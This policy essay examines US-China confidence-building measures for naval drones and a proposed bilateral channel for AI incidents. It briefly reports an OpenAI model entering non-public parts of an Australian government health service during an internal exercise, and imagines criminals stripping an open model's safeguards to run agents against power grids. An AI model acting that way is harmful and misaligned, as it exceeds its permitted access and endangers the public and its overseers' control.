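Shugart turned the idea into specific provisions in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The charity adviser Founders Pledge partly funded the work with a $100,000 grant and advised another fund to give the same amount for a workshop. In Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, its representative recalled a participant saying that the workshop had probably devoted more person-hours to the subject than all earlier work combined.

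Shugart's proposals cover autonomous vehicles, remotely piloted ones, and some loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target). Including remotely piloted vehicles is sensible because they differ from autonomous ones mostly in software, and they may switch to autonomous operation when someone jams their link. He does not propose a ban. Both navies already plan to use these systems in large numbers, and in a war each would try to cut the other's communications, so both have a strong reason to want drones that can operate on their own.

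Shugart builds on existing rules because both governments have already accepted them. If Pacific navies adopt a new provision together, the United States and China could also add it to their bilateral texts, as they did with CUES. Negotiators would also have less to argue about, which matters because, in Shugart's view, negotiating such measures can itself use up trust.

The gaps he finds are mostly places where the drafters assumed that somebody was aboard:

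- The MOU and CUES appear to exclude uncrewed ships from their definitions.
- The MOU discourages crews from shining lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.
- Captains are supposed to talk by radio, and a drone may be unable to answer on the usual frequencies.
- The 2015 air annex is ambiguous about how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions, and offers little guidance for two of them meeting.
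- The COLREGs require a lookout and give duties to a ship's master. They would need new provisions on remote operators, lights, sound signals and distress signals.

### Three steps

As a first step, which does not require China's consent, the United States would declare that it will apply the MOU and CUES to its own uncrewed ships and aircraft. Ideally, it would do so alongside other CUES members such as Japan, the Philippines and Australia. It would keep the right to suspend the declaration at any time.

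In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart gives three reasons for a unilateral American declaration. The American navy would probably program its drones to behave as declared anyway, so it would concede little. A declaration would put pressure on Beijing and frame later talks on American terms. Even if Chinese drones behaved dangerously, American ones would not add to the confusion. The first reason also limits the benefit, because a declaration that doesn't change how American drones behave can help only by making them easier for Chinese crews to predict. Shugart also concedes that an American first move might make China more suspicious.

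The second step is for the two sides to negotiate a small set of amendments through their existing maritime talks. The amendments would extend the current texts to uncrewed vessels and aircraft, and commit each side to following existing international guidance as far as practicable until the international bodies revise it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) already allows the two sides to change or add annexes by mutual consent, which is how they added the annex on aircraft.

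In the third step, each side would provide working radio frequencies for its drones where feasible, refrain from blinding the other's navigation sensors or interfering with its control systems, and fly its uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise hazards to others. The two sides would tell each other when a drone has "gone rogue", meaning its operators have lost effective control of it. In a crisis, they could also announce areas where drones would operate only unarmed. Neither side would put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed ship, aircraft or submarine.

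Either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from all of these measures except the nuclear one, for as long as it liked. That exemption is even broader than the MOU's qualifier about "mission requirements". It probably makes the package easier to sign, but it would also let a government drop most of the rules just as a dispute became serious.

### What each side could check

American and Chinese officers don't trust each other much, so Shugart prefers rules whose observance the other side can see. From a ship or aircraft nearby, a crew can often check:

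- where a drone is, how fast it is moving and whether it is inside an agreed area;
- its lights and markings, and in some cases whether it carries weapons;
- how it behaves in routine encounters;
- what it broadcasts, such as a voice warning or an automatic position report, which the crew can compare with their own radar.

Other facts are much harder to establish. An observer cannot tell whether a drone is under remote control or acting autonomously, or what its software will do if someone fires at it or comes too close. It can be unclear who owns a drone, because states sell them to one another and contractors operate some for navies. Small drones are easy to hide, so a limit on the number in an area would be hard to police. Nobody can know beforehand how a government will react to losing a drone.

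This test rules out some of the most obvious ideas for regulating military AI. A promise to keep a human in control of every armed drone might be valuable, but a rival could not confirm it by watching and might wrongly suspect cheating. A rule about passing distance applies whatever software is steering. Shugart does not always follow his own test, however. He says the presence of nuclear weapons is hard to verify, yet he makes a nuclear ban the one measure that neither side could suspend, presumably because he thinks the stakes justify it.

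China has a mixed record of support for verification. CNAS, drawing on a 2022 study by Tong Zhao, reports that Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger party, and that some believe the United States misused arms-control inspections to open up Soviet society. Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust, whereas China tends to want trust first. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

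Shugart's list partly avoids the first objection, because nobody has to let an inspector aboard. But a Chinese officer could reply that American sensors would do the checking by watching Chinese forces near the Chinese coast, which China has been trying to stop. The preference for multilateral arrangements is easier to accommodate. Negotiators could start with CUES, as Yan proposed in 2016, and leave the MOU until later.

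### An illustration: a drone that stops answering

Suppose an autonomous American surface vessel is patrolling the South China Sea when its satellite link fails. Its software keeps it heading for a pre-set recovery point, on a course that will take it very close to a Chinese frigate 10 nautical miles away. At a closing speed of 30 knots, they will meet in 20 minutes. The frigate's crew call on channel 16 and get no answer. They cannot tell whether the silence is a technical fault, a deliberate snub or the start of an attack.

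| | Existing rules | With Shugart's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover the drone? | The COLREGs do if it counts as a vessel; the MOU and CUES apparently do not | All of them do, at least for the American side after a declaration |
| How can the frigate's crew reach it? | Channel 16, which the drone may be unable to answer | An agreed working frequency, if the drone's radio still works |
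| May they jam its link or blind its sensors? | The MOU does not mention it | Both sides have agreed not to |
| Will anyone tell them that control is lost? | The MOU does not require it | The American operators notify them |
| May they take it aboard? | China could repeat its 2016 argument | The MOU's provision on salvage requires American consent |

A notice that the operators have lost control of the drone would probably help most, but it has to arrive within minutes, so the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) would be too slow. An American ship nearby could radio the frigate, or the drone could broadcast the warning automatically. The international collision regulations (COLREGs) already have a signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly, two black balls by day and two red lights at night, and drafters could adapt it.

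The frigate's captain could not confirm that the notice was true. A navy might even announce a loss of control to excuse a close pass it had ordered. But the lie would also hurt the navy, because it would be admitting that it could not control its own drones, and a second or third such failure near Chinese ships would look suspicious. If the notice is honest, it gives the captain a good reason to turn away instead of opening fire.

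### When a crisis has already begun

CNAS tested the proposals in a tabletop exercise, in which experts act out a crisis and discuss their choices. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran it at the workshop that Founders Pledge had helped to fund. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both had deployed large numbers of uncrewed systems. The organisers gave each group of players a different set of CBMs that the two countries were assumed to have adopted before the crisis.

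According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused them, or accepted and then ignored them. Shugart also concluded from the exercise that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. Founders Pledge lists American officials, officers, academics and staff of AI companies among the participants, but no Chinese officials. The players' conclusions are therefore better evidence of how Americans would use such rules than of how the PLA would respond.

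The measures may fail in a crisis because drones are useful for taking risks. A government that wants to show resolve can shoot down a drone without killing anyone, and the other government can accept the loss without going to war. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. The MQ-9 case is an example, since the United States lost an expensive aircraft and the two countries did not fight. Rules that fully protected drones would remove this option, and leaders might then have to choose between doing nothing and threatening a crewed ship. But a captain who expects drones to be treated as acceptable targets may attack one that his opponent values more than he realises.

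Shugart also accepts that CBMs can't restrain a state that wants to break them, and thinks they probably would not have prevented the MQ-9 collision. They may still limit the damage. After China and India agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, their troops fought deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but with fists and clubs instead of guns. A breach can also make a crisis worse, because the other side may use it to justify retaliation. Shugart supports the measures mainly for ordinary days, when an unintended collision could start a crisis.

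Neither government appears to have announced an amendment extending the MOU to uncrewed vessels. The United States also does not appear to have issued the unilateral declaration, although it does not need China's agreement to do so.

The international rules are also moving slowly. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that oversees the COLREGs, planned for voluntary guidance on autonomous ships to take effect in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028. It later set new targets of May 2026 for adopting the voluntary code and January 2032 for bringing a mandatory one into force. This delay weakens Shugart's second step, which relies on the IMO to fill in the details. The IMO's code is also meant for cargo ships, so navies would still need changes to the COLREGs themselves.

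## Can the same approach work for AI incidents beyond ships and aircraft?

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides held no second round before President Biden left office. That November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither the talks nor the affirmation created a hotline for use if an AI system did something dangerous.

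### What the governments have agreed in 2026

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

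American officials announced plans for an incident line earlier in the same month that Xi and Trump met in Washington (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Both governments then confirmed the plan. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the three sentences on the subject from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) beside the Chinese State Council's version. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, planned another exchange ("by November 2026" in the American text, "in November 2026" in the Chinese), and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Otherwise the two versions match closely.

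It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. The exchange may have been delayed, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

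EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would justify an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one.

The September texts also do not specify whether the channel covers military AI. The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), so they may intend the AI channel to be civilian. Bessent also said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But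 in the Chinese readout (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control. The readout does not mention military operations or the incident channel.

### Why ask for a line that may go unanswered?

Researchers were recommending crisis mechanisms for military AI well before the two governments agreed to one. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), by Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan of CNAS, describes several ways AI could make war between the United States and China more likely. It could upset the military balance and feed an arms race. Software that advises commanders could mislead or rush them, and AI-generated disinformation could confuse leaders in a crisis. Autonomous weapons could act in ways their operators did not intend. AI could also improve surveillance enough to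 make one side fear for the survival of its nuclear forces, or introduce faults into the systems that carry orders.

Only some of these dangers resemble a near-miss at sea. If an autonomous weapon misfires, one government can call the other to explain. But there is no incident to report when a country fears that better surveillance has exposed its submarines. An incident channel therefore covers the accidents on the CNAS list but leaves out much of the arms competition.

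Stokes and Sullivan recommended crisis mechanisms even though China had often left the existing ones unused. The case for them seems to be mainly that they cost little. Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary channel "among the lowest-cost instruments available", and governments can't easily agree on contacts and formats once a crisis has begun. A line that works only sometimes may still be worth having, as the American calls of autumn 2020 suggest. But officials who expect an answer may read a routine silence as hostile.

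### A dialogue modelled on the MMCA

The fullest plan for such a channel draws directly on the maritime talks. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a 2026 IAPS report, argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps a narrow scope and gives both sides something they value. Their dialogue would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
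- exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
- consulting after an incident to review what happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee specialist subgroups, much as the MMCA's annual meeting directs its working groups. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry, and military and civilian cybersecurity representatives. The two governments would introduce these arrangements in phases. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), would handle military AI "in the physical world", which presumably means drones and other weapons.

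Some incidents would fall on both sides of that division. If an AI agent corrupted a destroyer's navigation software and the ship veered towards a Chinese frigate, both the cybersecurity subgroup and the MMCA would cover the incident. Whichever group handled it, the frigate's captain would still need to hear about it by radio.

The post-incident review most closely matches what naval officers already do under the MMCA. The notification procedure adds more, because the MMCA never required anyone to report an incident while it was happening.

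Elmgren and Koh, in an earlier preview of IAPS's research, were more wary of the military. They recommended a voluntary bilateral channel run by civilian agencies, because political disputes tend to disrupt military institutions most. The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. They cited the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a precedent, since a State Department official directs it with a military officer as deputy.

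Politics can also disrupt civilian talks. After Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, China suspended cooperation on climate change, drug trafficking and several other matters along with the military talks. In July 2024 it halted diplomat-led arms-control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Civilian hosts probably make talks somewhat more likely to continue through such disputes, but expertise is a stronger reason to choose them, since few naval officers could judge whether a stolen model was dangerous.

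The preview also suggests routine exchanges to keep the channel in use between emergencies. These would help officials learn whom to call and what a normal message looks like, but would not by themselves give a Chinese official permission to answer.

### Chinese views

China's government has publicly welcomed the dialogue with the United States, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two countries must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control. It says they should then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and how to deal with a side that fails to report.

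This is stricter than the American proposal. Elmgren and Koh want a channel with no enforceable commitments, while Yuyuan Tantian says it can't remain a verbal promise. The commentary's reason is that without notifications, the two sides would have no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It does not explain who would enforce the duty. The encounter agreements suggest that the United States and China would struggle to accept any judge, but a deadline for replying could still be useful without one.

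Yuyuan Tantian also wants China to take a full part in discussions of AI and other countries to have a voice. Chinese leaders often describe the equal treatment they want as reciprocity. According to Xiong, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation on drugs, migration and fraud could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will ask for concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things, and they see signs that this is happening. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and experts in both countries were alarmed by Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic limited.

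A deeper objection is that an incident channel does nothing to reduce the rivalry itself. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. American policy on AI fits this description fairly well. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Bessent then said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese official could reasonably say that the two countries should deal with these measures first, as Chinese officials have said of American surveillance at sea.

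This argument is strong as a prediction, because China may well close the channel after a new round of export controls. It is a much weaker reason to delay opening the channel until the dispute over export controls is settled. Crews at sea needed safety rules even while the two countries disagreed over surveillance, and a criminal group's attack on a Chinese hospital would be just as harmful whether or not Chinese companies could buy American chips.

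### Testing the comparison with ships

The two navies already shared the COLREGs when they began negotiating. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for which AI incidents deserve notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical event could therefore look like an attack. But Elmgren and Koh point to the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents and to existing databases of AI harms, which officials could use to draft a standard reporting form. Agreeing on a form is also much easier than agreeing on how AI systems should behave.

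A frigate's crew can see a destroyer turn towards them, but nobody outside an AI company can see a model misbehave on the company's own servers, or a thief copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The incident would probably fall below Elmgren and Koh's threshold, which requires danger to life or property and an urgent large-scale response, but it shows how much a government may depend on a company to tell it what happened. Elmgren and Koh admit that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but argue that building them will take time and the channel should not wait. That is a fair reply, though until those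 systems are built, a lack of reports through the channel could mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody has told the government.

A captain at sea usually knows whom to contact, because he can call the ship in front of him. In an AI incident, an American official might need to reach the Chinese foreign ministry, the cyberspace regulator or the company that built the model. This is the easiest difference to fix, because each government can name one office, staff it at all hours and give it a list of technical contacts. Giving that office the authority to speak for its government is harder, and Chinese duty officers seem to have lacked that authority after the 2001 collision between a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter.

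Warships and military aircraft also belong to states, whose commanders can order them to turn away, but private companies build most advanced AI and can't recall a model once they publish its weights. Governments still have some influence over developers. CAISI has agreements to test models from the main American laboratories before release, the Chinese regulator assesses models too, and Godek and Elmgren propose including industry representatives in the dialogue. Private ownership may make notification easier, because a government can report a company's mistake without admitting one of its own. The company might be less willing, since the report could expose its secrets or negligence.

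Speed is a harder problem. The drone in the earlier example took 20 minutes to reach the frigate, which left time for a radio call. AI agents can attack thousands of computers in that time, so a phone call between diplomats would come too late to stop them. The channel can realistically only influence what leaders believe over the next few hours or days, before they decide whether to retaliate. Even that requires a faster link than the DTL, where a reply can take a day.

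The comparison is probably weakest on attribution. A warship can be identified by its flag and hull number, but an attack by an AI agent can pass through servers in several countries, and knowing which country the model comes from does little to identify its user. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution and intelligence exchanges out of the channel and send clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere, so that technical staff don't have to argue about blame. But officials often won't know at the start whether a state was responsible, and their leaders will most want to know whether the other side did it. The best available compromise may be to exchange facts that each side can check against its own records, and let each draw its own conclusions.

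All of these replies concern what happens after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that notification starts to work only after an incident, and argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The naval agreements included comparable preventive requirements in their conduct rules. On AI, the governments have so far agreed to exchange views.

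### An illustration: an attack that neither government ordered

Suppose a criminal group downloads a Chinese company's openly published model, removes its safeguards, and runs it as a team of AI agents on rented American servers. The agents find a flaw in control software that electricity companies in both countries use. Within an hour, substations fail in Texas and Guangdong.

American investigators soon recognise the Chinese model, and Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in Virginia. Both findings are correct but suggest the wrong culprit. No encounter rule applies. Either defence minister could request a call on the DTL, but the people who understood the attack would probably not be on it.

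Through a channel like the one Elmgren and Koh describe, the American office could send a notice within an hour or two. It would list the time of the first failure, the affected software, the addresses of the attacking servers, and what investigators did not yet know. Chinese engineers could compare it with their own logs and find the same addresses. The American government could then ask the cloud company to cut off the servers, and the Chinese developer could help both sides predict how the altered model would behave.

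Each government would have a reason to hesitate. A rival could use a notice that describes the flaw to shut down American substations that engineers have not yet repaired, so American officials might leave out the technical detail that would make the message most convincing. An agreed form could help by letting governments give server addresses and times first, and describe the flaw only after a repair was ready.

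The Chinese side might also suspect a trick, since a state could damage some of its own equipment to hide an attack on someone else's. Matching logs would make an honest account more plausible but wouldn't prove it. If the attack came a week after an arms sale to Taiwan, the Chinese office might have orders not to reply. It could still pass the notice to leaders in Beijing, who would then know, before they chose a response, that the same servers had attacked Texas.
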